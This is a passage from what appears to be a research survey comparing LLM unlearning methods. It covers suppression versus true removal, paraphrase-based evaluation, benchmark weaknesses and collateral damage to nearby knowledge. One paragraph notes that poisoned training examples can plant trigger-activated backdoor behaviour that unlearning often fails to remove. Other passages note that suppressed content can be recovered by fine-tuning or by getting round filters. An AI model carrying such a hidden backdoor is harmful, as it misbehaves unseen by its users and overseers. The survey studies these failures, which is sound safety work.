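It is also uncertain whether sequence-level or token-level methods keep more general capability. Token selection has helped when researchers added it to a given loss. In TokenUnlearn's WMDP tests, for example, adding it to RMU kept more of Qwen-3-8B's MMLU accuracy. This is evidence for selecting tokens within one method, but not for ranking token-level methods as a family above sequence-level ones. On TOFU with the 8B model, tuned RMU without selection retained slightly more than ATWU, though Yüce and colleagues ran each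 final test only once.

Combining scores from different papers can't fill these gaps. After WMDP unlearning on Zephyr-7B, LLMU lowered MMLU accuracy by 6.3 points in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by 14.2 in those by Liu and colleagues. The fixed instruction also lowered it by 6.3 points in the first tests, but by only 1.1 in the second. The model and both benchmarks were the same, so the discrepancies must come from the settings, the wording of the instruction or the way each group scored the answers. They are larger than most of the differences between families. None of the four groups tested ECO or GUARD against ATWU, so the most promising gated and token-level methods have not yet been compared directly.

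## Whether the content is removed or only unsaid

Even a direct comparison of ECO and ATWU on ordinary questions wouldn't show whether the content had been removed from the weights. Either method might stop a model from saying that Mirela Dostan was born in Lisbon. ECO would leave the birthplace in the weights, because it only garbles the question. ATWU changes the weights, but a wrong answer afterwards doesn't prove that the birthplace is no longer in them.

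Suppression stops a model from saying something, while removal takes away its ability to say it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds an intermediate stage, in which the model's internal representations still hold the knowledge, but more weakly. It classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression, even though they change the weights.

### Two definitions of success

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" too freely. They would reserve it for making a model nearly indistinguishable from the retrained model. One common way to state this compares the outcome of unlearning, $X$, with the outcome of retraining, $Y$. Both vary from run to run because training is partly random. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes, the definition requires that

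$$\Pr[X \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[Y \in S] + \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr[Y \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[X \in S] + \delta$$

with small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The outcomes can be weights, or they can be behaviour, such as the answer to a question.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) instead defines success by what the model says. For every query $x$ and every fact $k$ that the model should forget,

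$$\Pr[\,y \in \mathcal{Y}(k) \mid x\,] \le \tau$$

where $y$ is the model's response, $\mathcal{Y}(k)$ is the set of responses that reveal the fact, and $\tau$ is a small tolerance. The model should otherwise be as capable as before.

A model can satisfy the output definition and fail the retraining definition. Suppose a retrained model, when asked where Dostan was born, guesses some city 95% of the time and otherwise says it doesn't know. A model that always answers "No idea" never reveals Lisbon, so it satisfies the output definition. It fails the retraining definition because it never names a city, while the retrained model does so with probability 0.95, so $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.95.

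A model can also fail the output definition even though it behaves like the retrained model. If the forget set contains Dostan's biography but a retained newspaper article also gives her birthplace, the retrained model will output "Lisbon". According to Yoon and colleagues, a correctly unlearned model should do the same, because it learned the fact from data it may keep.

The retraining definition also covers skills as well as facts. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning examples without permission. After unlearning, the model could refuse every question in that dataset and still solve new problems better than a model retrained without them, so the developer would still benefit from the data.

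Prompt-based methods don't remove anything, since the weights stay the same. Wang and colleagues present this as a strength of CAP, because a developer can restore the knowledge in full by switching off the small model that writes the prefixes. That would be useful if an unlearning request was mistaken or withdrawn.

Advocates of changing the weights usually aim to remove the content rather than just keep it unsaid, so they need stronger evidence. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing output probabilities, RMU as obfuscating internal representations, and training on "I don't know" as teaching the model to refuse. In their view, none of these guarantees that the model will match one retrained without the content.

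Matching a retrained model on a benchmark doesn't prove that the content was removed. ECO scored close to 1 for forget quality on TOFU, meaning that the test found almost no difference between its truth ratios and the retrained model's, yet its weights still held the information about all the authors. Yoon and colleagues also want tests that modify the model after unlearning and check whether the content returns more easily than it would in a retrained model.

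### Asking in more than one way

If a model has lost a fact, it should fail however someone words the question. Singh and colleagues built their evaluation on this idea. It has four steps:

1. Language models write paraphrases of each forget question, 15 for the LPF dataset of historical facts and nine for RWKU.
2. The unlearned model answers each paraphrase twice, once on its own and once after three random retained questions with their answers, which encourage it to answer.
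3. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, sees the question and the correct answer and judges whether each response is right.
4. The fact counts as forgotten only if every response is wrong.

The judge replaces ROUGE-L recall. On 360 queries that people had also marked, it agreed with them far better than ROUGE-L did.

Under the worst-case rule, the models appeared to have forgotten much less. On LPF, the rule raised accuracy on the forget set, compared with asking a single question, by 31% for the original model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and by up to 43% for the unlearned versions. On RWKU, the increase was 17% for the original model and between 6% and 28% for the unlearned versions. These figures appear to be percentage points. The table gives the worst-case accuracy, in percent, after Singh and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini.

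| Method | Direct questions | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.6 | 91.0 |
| Refusal training | 74.8 | 89.1 |
| ICUL | 67.9 | 85.5 |
| NPO | 50.4 | 55.4 |
| SimNPO | 42.7 | 54.2 |
| DPO | 42.0 | 48.2 |
| GradDiff | 22.1 | 22.3 |
| JensUn | 6.1 | 16.3 |

ICUL, the prompt-based method that adds mislabelled examples, barely suppressed the facts. It also lowered accuracy on questions about neighbouring facts from 60.8% to 38.8%. Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect on RWKU with Zephyr-7B, where ICUL reduced the similarity between the model's answers and the reference answers from 63.0 to 30.3. The two groups used different models, but the scoring probably explains part of the gap, since a correct answer that shares few words with the reference gets a low similarity score and can be mistaken for forgetting.

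JensUn, which trains the model towards a fixed refusal, did best among the methods in the table, but the model still produced more than twice as many facts in fill-in-the-blank items as in direct questions. When the number of people rose from 10 to 20 with the same settings, accuracy on direct questions increased from 6.1% to 16.9%.

Worst-case accuracy can rise a lot because one correct answer counts as success. If a model has an independent 5% chance of answering each of 30 prompts correctly, it would usually seem to have forgotten the fact when asked once, but it would answer at least one of the 30 correctly 79% of the time.

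Correct answers by chance add up in the same way. On the same assumptions, a retrained model that answered correctly by chance 2% of the time would appear to have learned 45% of the facts. Answers to paraphrases aren't independent, so the effect should be smaller than this. Singh and colleagues also limit it on LPF by asking only for specific dates, names and places, which are hard to guess.

The problem is more serious on TOFU because, as Singh and colleagues point out, many of its questions have yes-or-no answers. A retrained model would get about half of these right in any one wording, and more in the worst case across wordings, while a model that always answered "No idea" would get none. Judged forgetting therefore favours refusals, and a score near 100% may mean that the model reveals less than a retrained model would. Readers can't tell from the score when this has happened, because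 judged forgetting involves no retrained model.

Other evaluations find that forgetting depends on wording. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that methods often erase knowledge in the form used for training but leave it largely intact in equivalent forms. This happens when the test uses a different kind of task, or tokens that the unlearning data didn't contain.

*Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) tested unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B with a Harry Potter dataset, using rephrased versions of the forget examples. Every method performed poorly on these, and the probability score differed from the retrained model's by up to 43.48%. The methods also performed poorly on questions one step of reasoning away from the forgotten fact. For Dostan, that might be a question about which country she was born in.

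### When two measures of forgetting disagree

Yüce and colleagues measured both extraction strength and judged forgetting on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The methods they tested included FUNDIAL, the variant of UNDIAL that changes the model's predictions only for nouns. In the table, the extraction gap is extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set, so a larger gap is better.

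| Method | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction gap | Judged forgetting | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUNDIAL | 0.047 | 0.712 | 40.9 | 35.4 |
| WGA | 0.062 | 0.696 | 50.0 | 41.5 |
| SatImp | 0.043 | 0.704 | 64.7 | 60.7 |
| ATWU | 0.035 | 0.717 | 84.4 | 78.1 |

FUNDIAL and ATWU are almost equal when measured by extraction strength, but ATWU forgot about twice as much according to the judge's scores. Their retain-set scores fell by similar amounts, 5.6 for FUNDIAL and 6.3 for ATWU, so the two measures differ almost entirely on forgetting.

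Extraction strength can miss surviving knowledge because it requires an exact match. Suppose the unlearned model answers, "The author Mirela Dostan was born in the city of Lisbon, and that is where her life started." The original answer has "began" instead of "started", and the other 19 of its 20 tokens are the same. The model can't complete the original exactly until it receives the first 19 tokens, so its extraction strength is 0.05, close to FUNDIAL's average, even though it named Lisbon. If its answer differed only in the final full stop, the score would be zero.

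Tuning for a large extraction gap may have made this worse, because it could favour settings that change the wording without removing the fact. All four methods in the table had gaps of about 0.7, while their net scores ranged from 35.4 to 78.1.

### Whether narrow penalties block only one wording

FUNDIAL's low judged score is not enough to show that acting on a few tokens leaves the fact available in other wordings, because ATWU is also selective and the two methods use different losses.

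A narrow penalty may still leave the fact recoverable, because a loss on "Lisbon" alone trains against one token at one point in one sentence. The model might still say that Dostan came from Portugal's capital, or name her when someone asks which novelists were born in Lisbon. A sequence-level loss trains on the same sentence, so it isn't obviously safer, but it also changes the model's predictions of the words leading up to the fact, which might affect more ways of asking about it.

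The closest thing to a direct test is evidence against the suspicion. In the four-way comparison by Yüce and colleagues, penalising only the labelled tokens rather than all tokens nearly doubled judged forgetting under the saturated loss, and also raised it under plain gradient ascent. That score takes the worst case over several paraphrases, so both increases reflect more forgetting across wordings.

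That test used one small model, which had learned each fact recently and in a single wording. Tuning also gave the methods different strengths. The paraphrases kept each question's meaning, so the test didn't cover reversed questions such as the one about novelists from Lisbon.

On the real people in RWKU, ATWU's judged forgetting was only slightly higher than WGA's, and JensUn, which acts on every token, scored highest. These results don't suggest that narrow penalties are especially prone to leaving facts retrievable through other wordings, though they can't rule it out.

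Training on more wordings can also reduce the problem. On LPF, Singh and colleagues gave every method five paraphrases of each forget question during unlearning and used different paraphrases for the evaluation. A token-level method could do the same, but the relevant tokens would have to be identified in each paraphrase.

### Filters that pass the benchmarks

If a benchmark measures only outputs, a system that removes nothing can do well on it. Thaker and colleagues showed this in 2024 by comparing instructions and filters with fine-tuning on three benchmarks. They concluded that the simple methods' results were comparable to those of fine-tuning, although how closely they matched varied.

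In the benchmark from *Who's Harry Potter?*, GPT-4 rates answers to 300 questions on a scale of 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. A fixed instruction halved Llama-2-7B's score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. With the same instruction, Llama-2-13B scored lower than the 7B model did after 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored lower still. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that these larger models can't be compared directly with a smaller fine-tuned one, but their results suggest that instructions work better on more capable models.

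On TOFU, the instruction didn't change the model's answers. But a filter that searched the output for the forgotten authors' names blocked every answer about them on the 1% split and 92% of such answers on the 10% split, and it let through all the correct answers about retained authors.

The WMDP results were mixed. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for MT-Bench, which is a score where higher is better. The SSD and RMU results come from Li and colleagues.

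| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Fixed instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 6.81 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 | 6.48 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

The input filter suppressed about as much as SSD and did much less general damage, so calling it comparable to fine-tuning is fair for SSD. RMU had no effect on chemistry, but it suppressed considerably more than the filter on biosecurity and cybersecurity, where the claim is too generous.

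Thaker and colleagues see their results partly as a sign of weaknesses in the benchmarks. Searching for names works on TOFU because nearly every question mentions exactly one author, so it is easy to tell which answers to block. The truth ratio also fails with this filter, because most of the paraphrased correct answers contain the author's name and so get a probability of zero, which puts a zero in the ratio's denominator. Thaker and colleagues recommend test questions that are harder to sort into those to block and those to answer, and measures that can distinguish a filter from a change to the weights.

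Yoon and colleagues make a similar criticism. TOFU's original test compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later studies omit that comparison and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. RWKU has no retrained model, and WMDP targets a dangerous capability rather than a specific part of the training data. In their view, these two benchmarks measure suppression, and counting a missing answer as success favors methods designed to suppress answers.

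Yoon and colleagues accept that withholding an answer is often sufficient when the aim is only to control outputs. Thaker and colleagues argue that if people can reach a model only through an online interface, they can observe only its outputs, and a filter could protect the data as well as fine-tuning does. They also point out that fine-tuning has often proved brittle. However, their 2024 study assumed that users would ask ordinary questions and wouldn't try to get round the filter, so its results don't show how well filters work against people who do.

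### When the difference matters

Later training, even on unrelated material, can bring back content that a weight-based method seemed to have removed, and so can compressing the weights. Singh and colleagues found that training on unrelated material restored about half of the LPF facts after gradient difference, but very few after RMU or JensUn. A model retrained without those facts would have had none to recover, so their return suggests that the unlearning at least partly suppressed them rather than removing them.

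JensUn teaches the model a fixed refusal, which Yoon and colleagues would class as a change in the model's policy, but it did well on the kind of recovery test they recommend. We therefore can't tell from a method's training target alone how much knowledge is left in the weights.

The difference matters most when a developer releases the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's prompt or gate, so prompt-based unlearning offers no protection. Changes to the weights stay with the model, but they prevent recovery of the content only to the extent that they removed it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* predicts that suppression will hold against people who can only send the model ordinary queries, and that true forgetting will hold even against people who have the weights.

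If the developer released the model before unlearning, existing copies still contain the content, even if it is completely removed from the new version. Thaker and colleagues think that unlearning for privacy may then be pointless. They see more value in unlearning for safety, since companies that build products on a model have a reason to switch to a less harmful version.

On a hosted service, the company controls the prompt, the gate and the weights, so suppression may be enough as long as the gate catches the relevant queries. But the content is still in the weights, and the company will have to deal with it again if it later releases them or trains a new model from them.

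Legal erasure is a harder case because machine-learning researchers disagree about what it requires. Singh and colleagues take the right to be forgotten to require that nobody can recover the information, and they cite this to support their worst-case test. Yoon and colleagues take a deletion request to require removing the influence of particular data, which would allow a model to keep a fact it had also learned from other data. Thaker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had conclusively shown that either fine-tuning or filtering meets legal requirements, and that future legal definitions might require changes to the weights. These are researchers' readings of the law, not decisions by courts or data-protection authorities, and they don't establish whether blocking an output counts as erasure.

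If the law required only that the service stop revealing Dostan's birthplace, a reliable filter might be enough. If it required the company to stop holding the information, a filter would not satisfy the request, and one that stored her name and birthplace to block them would add another copy. If it required only the removal of one document's influence, the company could comply and the model could still output "Lisbon" because of the newspaper article.

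Safety requests usually target a capability rather than a particular document. A developer who wants to stop a model from helping with weapons doesn't much care which pages it learned from, and a model retrained without those pages would be a poor standard if it could still work out the dangerous answer from harmless chemistry. Yoon and colleagues regard what to block as a policy question, since someone has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or also some general chemistry. Suppression can be the right goal here, but it has to withstand users who try to defeat it.

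Removal matters for safety when the unwanted data has changed how the model behaves. For example, an attacker may have planted training examples that make the model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. Stopping the model from repeating those examples wouldn't remove the behaviour they taught. Yoon and colleagues cite tests across several kinds of attack and model in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour, even when the forget set consisted entirely of the planted examples.

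## What happens to knowledge close to the target

Unlearning can also damage knowledge outside the target. The form of the loss function and the choice of tokens both affect this damage, but it may depend mostly on how closely the target is connected to the knowledge the model should keep. If so, the developer's choice of which examples to forget and which to protect would matter more than whether the method acts on whole answers, single tokens or whole queries.

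### Damage by distance

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each set separately, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After each run, they measured perplexity on the forget set, other passages about the same topic and passages about the other topics.

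In all six combinations of model and method, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other text about the same topic and least on other topics. On Llama, gradient ascent multiplied perplexity by 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on the same topic and 2.42 on other topics, so the damage extended beyond the targeted topic.

The effects were smaller when measured with multiple-choice questions about the passages. In the same setting, accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The order is the same, but accuracy fell only slightly more on the same topic than on other topics. The model still correctly answered 52% of the questions about the passages it was meant to forget.

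Damage depended more on the method than on distance from the target. NPO and UNDIAL multiplied perplexity on the forget set by only 1.05 to 1.65, a smaller increase than gradient ascent on Llama caused on unrelated passages. But NPO and UNDIAL also produced much less forgetting, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do the least damage for the same amount of forgetting.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, found a similar pattern among individual retained examples. They measured each example's distance from the forget set in the model's internal representations:

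$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h_x - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h_x - \mu)}$$

Here $h_x$ is the representation of the retained example, $\mu$ is the average representation of the forget set, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the forget set varies in each direction. A difference between $h_x$ and $\mu$ counts for more in directions where the forget examples hardly vary. After unlearning, the model's answers to the retained examples closest to the forget set differed most from its original answers, as measured by ROUGE-L.

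MMLU scores again did not reveal this kind of damage. Xu and colleagues compared 15 methods and variants on RWKU, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of its original 63.3%, while the score on facts neighbouring the targets fell from 87.6 to between 61.4 and 81.4.

### Predicting the damage

If damage depends on distance, a developer may be able to estimate it before changing the model. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict a damage ratio for each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set:

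$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{perplexity before}) \text{ on the evaluation set}}{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{perplexity before}) \text{ on the forget set}}$$

A ratio of 0 means the evaluation set was unharmed, and a ratio of 1 means it was harmed as much as the target. For gradient ascent on Llama, the average perplexity increases give ratios of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

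The predictors used 80 features of the texts, such as length, vocabulary and similarity of meaning, but nothing from the unlearned model. The most informative feature was the distance between the centres of the two sets. On a topic the predictors had not been trained on, the best of the three types explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and unlearning method. But the types differed considerably. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one explained 75% of the variation and another only 26%.

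It's less clear how well the predictors rank forget sets by risk, because the paper gives inconsistent figures. It reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on the two models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, but elsewhere gives 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama under what it describes as the same test. A correlation of 0.59 would still help a developer decide which forget sets to check first, but it wouldn't justify skipping the check after unlearning.

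### Protecting the nearest examples

Xu and colleagues use distance to decide which retained examples the model should practise most. They rank the retain set from nearest to farthest and give each example a sampling weight of

$$w(x) = 1 + \beta\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\lceil \alpha N \rceil}\right)$$

where $N$ is the size of the retain set, $\alpha$ is the share of it that gets extra weight, and $\beta$ sets how much. Suppose there are 1,000 retained examples, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 2. The nearest example then appears about three times as often as a distant one, the 100th appears twice as often, and those beyond the 200th get no extra practice. The developer needs to compute the ranking only once, because it hardly changed during training.

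KARU is an unlearning method that uses reinforcement learning. It builds on RULE, an earlier method that gives the model one reward for each complete answer. KARU instead gives a reward of −1 for each token that names a targeted fact and +1 for each token of a refusal, and reverses the signs on retained questions. It also spreads out the model's predictions at the tokens that carry the facts.

Xu and colleagues added these parts one after another, using two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. Lower forget scores and higher neighbour scores are better.

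| Version | Forget, PPO | Neighbours, PPO | Forget, GRPO | Neighbours, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward per answer | 30.3 | 61.4 | 32.5 | 71.9 |
| Token rewards added | 27.7 | 63.9 | 25.6 | 70.4 |
| Spread-out predictions added | 24.0 | 61.6 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| Sampling by distance added | 23.7 | 67.7 | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Moving from whole answers to tokens improved forgetting under both algorithms, but had a small and inconsistent effect on the score for neighbouring facts, raising it by 2.5 points under PPO and lowering it by 1.5 under GRPO. Sampling by distance raised that score by about 6 points under both. This supports the view that closeness matters more than granularity, though under GRPO the sampling mostly reversed a loss from the previous step. Even the full method left the neighbour score 16 to 20 points below its original level.

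The same study compares NPO, which penalises whole answers, with PALU, which acts only on the first tokens of each sensitive phrase. The results differed for each of the three models.

| Model | Forget, NPO | Forget, PALU | Neighbours, NPO | Neighbours, PALU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.5 | 38.0 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.4 | 40.3 | 56.6 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 | 37.3 | 41.8 | 42.7 |

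On Llama-3-8B, PALU kept more of the neighbouring facts than NPO but forgot less of the target. It did worse than NPO on both measures with the smaller Llama model, and slightly better on both with Qwen. Acting on fewer tokens, as PALU does, therefore did not reliably protect neighbouring facts.

One reason may be that a loss on the whole answer changes some tokens more than others. Xu and colleagues measured how far RULE had moved the model's predictions on 300 questions about Stephen King. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.25 at ordinary tokens and 0.77 at tokens that carried the facts. Although RULE rewards only complete answers, most of its effect was on the tokens that a token-level method would select.

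### How the model learned the facts

The studies of distance show a correlation between closeness to the target and damage, so something else about the nearby examples could explain the damage. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested closeness more directly in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* by teaching models the same set of facts in different forms, then trying to remove the same facts each time.

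The main tests used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. One dataset contained 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as who was whose father, and the other was an extended version of TOFU. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent and *task vectors*. The second method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, measures how its weights change, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

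Wu and colleagues scored each run by how much of the knowledge it was meant to keep the model still had as it forgot more of the target. A score of 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate. When each training text contained a single fact in several wordings, scores were mostly around 0.6 or higher. When the model had learned several facts from one paragraph and had to forget only some of them, scores were close to 0.5 in every case except gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B.

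Unlearning worked better when the developer removed all the facts in a paragraph together. It also worked better when each fact had its own sentence than when a sentence combined several facts. Both versions of the paragraph contained the same facts, so the difference must come from how the training text combined them.

Facts that the model had learned in three wordings were harder to remove than facts it had learned in one. Teaching only the retained facts in three wordings made unlearning easier, probably because those facts were less easily lost. When both the retained facts and the facts to be removed had three wordings, unlearning still worked better overall.

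These results may help explain why methods that do well on TOFU often do more damage on RWKU. TOFU teaches each fact in its own question-answer pair, whereas a model usually learns about a famous person from paragraphs that mix many facts. Wu and colleagues suggest that such differences may explain some of the variation between benchmarks. However, they tested only facts that models had learned in fine-tuning, and both their main methods act on the whole text. Their experiments therefore don't show whether selecting tokens would have helped with the mixed paragraphs.

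### Which examples to forget

Developers rarely control how a model learned something, but they can choose the forget set. *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) found that models lost more utility when their internal representations of the forget set's questions varied more. The loss was not strongly related to other properties, such as the model's confidence.

UPCORE therefore drops the most unusual examples from the forget set before unlearning. It finds them with an *isolation forest*, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random, so that unusual examples end up alone after only a few splits. In the main experiments, Patil and colleagues dropped 10% of the forget set this way and applied gradient ascent, refusal training or NPO to Llama-3.1-8B. With each method, UPCORE gave a better balance between forgetting and utility than unlearning on the full forget set or a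 random part of it.

The model mostly forgot the dropped examples anyway, because unlearning spread to them from the similar examples that remained. UPCORE uses the same spread that harms retained neighbours. If someone asked a developer to remove 20 facts about Dostan, UPCORE would leave two out of the unlearning set, and the developer would have to check that the model had lost those too.

Su and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that forget sets with more similar passages did more damage relative to how much the model forgot. But the two studies measure both similarity and damage differently, and Su and colleagues' figure comes from a regression with many overlapping features, which makes any single coefficient unreliable. Distance between the forget set and the retained material is a better-supported warning sign than variety within the forget set.

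It can be hard to say which texts belong in the forget set for a copyrighted work. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) examined requests to stop a model from reciting particular songs and books. They found parts of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Elsewhere, its lyrics appeared in a Python file and a restaurant review. About a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched a corpus from before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A forget set that includes every matching passage may therefore include text that the model should keep.

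Jha and colleagues built a benchmark called CleanSlate from 4,616 songs and 50 books. Each request covers 50 works that the model can partly recite. They count a passage as *extractable* if, given 100 characters of it, the model assigns a probability of at least 0.1% to the next 100. They compared forget sets built from ordinary text searches with one built directly from the test passages, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. The middle columns give the percentage fall in extractable passages, and the last column gives the average change on six general tests, in percentage points.

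| Forget set | Method | Requested works | Other works | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| Text search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| Text search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

No combination was selective. Whenever a method removed nearly all the passages requested for removal, it also removed about five sixths of the extractable passages from other works. With the test passages as the forget set, SimNPO and UNDIAL did almost the same damage to other works, although SimNPO penalises whole answers and UNDIAL gives the model a new target at each token. Their results on the general tests differed far more.

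This fits the view that closeness limits what any method can do, but the closeness here is unusual. Jha and colleagues didn't choose the other works for their similarity to the requested ones. The works' one certain similarity is that the model can recite them, so unlearning may have weakened recitation in general. The forget sets also differed in size, and larger ones led to more training steps, so their content doesn't fully explain the gap between text search and test passages.

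### Two questions in one prompt

Retained and forgotten knowledge can also meet in a single query. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, paired a forget question with a retain question in one prompt, in both orders. Their separability score is

$$\text{SEPS} = \max(\text{RIS} - \text{FIS},\; 0)$$

where RIS is the average quality of the answers to the retain questions and FIS is the same for the forget questions. A model that answers everything scores about 0, as does one that refuses everything. A score of 1 would mean that it answered every retain question perfectly and revealed nothing about the forget questions.

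One study tested ten methods on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. All ten change the weights and act on whole answers. On the 1% split, gradient ascent, NPO and a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible scored below 0.04. When a forget question appeared with a retain question, these models did about as badly on the retain question as on a forget question asked alone.

The refusal methods did better, at 0.16 to 0.28, but they were trained on single questions and often handled only the first question in a prompt properly. When a prompt contained two retain questions, the models answered the second worse than they answered a forget question asked alone. When it contained two forget questions, they revealed more in answering the first than when it was asked alone.

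Jeung and colleagues then trained models on prompts that mixed the two kinds of question. This raised the score to 0.55 for refusal training and 0.18 for the method that maximises uncertainty. Both versions still act on whole answers, so much of the problem came from the training examples rather than from a failure to select tokens. Refusal training also worked well when the forget question came first, but the uncertainty method did not.

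The study doesn't include token-level methods among its baselines, so it doesn't test how they perform on mixed prompts. For prompt-based unlearning, Jeung and colleagues cite Thaker and colleagues (2024), who found that ECO, like NPO, failed to distinguish the two kinds of question when they shared a prompt.

ECO has difficulty with mixed prompts because its gate makes one decision about the whole query. If the gate flags a prompt that contains both a forget question and a retain question, ECO garbles both questions; otherwise, the model answers both. Even a gate that never makes a mistake on single questions has no correct option here, so the usual false-positive rate doesn't measure this loss. A developer could split the prompt and classify each question separately, but that works only if the questions are independent.

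### One city in two facts

The Dostan example can show, by reasoning rather than experiment, how the three families would treat a fact that shares a word with the target. Suppose the retain set includes *The Tram Inspector*, a novel by another invented author, and the model has learned the sentence "The novel is set in the city of Lisbon." The model should forget where Dostan was born but remember where the novel is set.

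A sequence-level loss would penalise all 20 tokens of the answer about Dostan. Five of them, "in the city of Lisbon", also appear in the retained answer about the novel. With the starting probabilities used earlier, these five would receive 0.30 of the total initial push of 1.05. A token-level loss would spare "in the city of" but would still push on "Lisbon" with the same strength, 0.10, so it would protect the phrasing of the retained answer but not the word that carries its content.

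Both families would need the retain loss to protect the word "Lisbon". It would still count as forget-specific under Yüce and colleagues' definition, but that doesn't guarantee that training would separate Dostan's birthplace from the novel's setting. This would probably be harder if the model had learned both facts from one paragraph, or if the retain set left out the novel.

A gate would do better on a question about the novel alone, because the question doesn't mention Dostan. A good gate would let it through, and the original model would answer "Lisbon". But if someone asked about Dostan's birthplace and the novel's setting together, an output filter would block the whole answer. GUARD would block the word "Lisbon" throughout, so the model would probably give the wrong setting too.

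Some questions can't be separated into a part the model should answer and a part it should forget. If a user asks whether *The Tram Inspector* is set in the city where Dostan was born, a correct "yes" reveals her birthplace to anyone who knows where the novel is set. No choice of tokens, sequences or queries to target can preserve that answer and hide her birthplace.

### Varying granularity and closeness together

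None of these six studies varies granularity and closeness independently in the same experiment. Xu and colleagues come nearest by adding token-level rewards and then sampling by distance. But they never test the sampling with one reward per answer, so the effect of each change might depend on the other. Wu and colleagues vary closeness but test only methods that act on the whole text. The comparisons of NPO and SimNPO with UNDIAL change the loss as well as its granularity.

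A suitable study could start from Wu and colleagues' design and teach a model invented facts at three levels of closeness: in separate texts, in separate sentences of one paragraph, and in the same sentence. It would then apply the same saturated loss to every token in one version and only to hand-labelled tokens in another, and compare both with the original model behind a gate. The study would need to compare the methods at equal levels of forgetting, run each test with and without the target's neighbours in the retain set, and ask questions both singly and in mixed prompts.

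Testing the two weight-changing methods at three levels of closeness, with two retain sets and five random seeds, would require 60 unlearning runs, a tenth of the number in *PreUnlearn*. If granularity matters most, token selection should reduce the damage to neighbouring facts by a similar amount at every level of closeness. If closeness matters most, the damage should grow from one level to the next by more than token selection reduces it. Token selection might also help when the facts come from separate texts but not when they share a sentence, and a study would have to vary both granularity and closeness to detect this.
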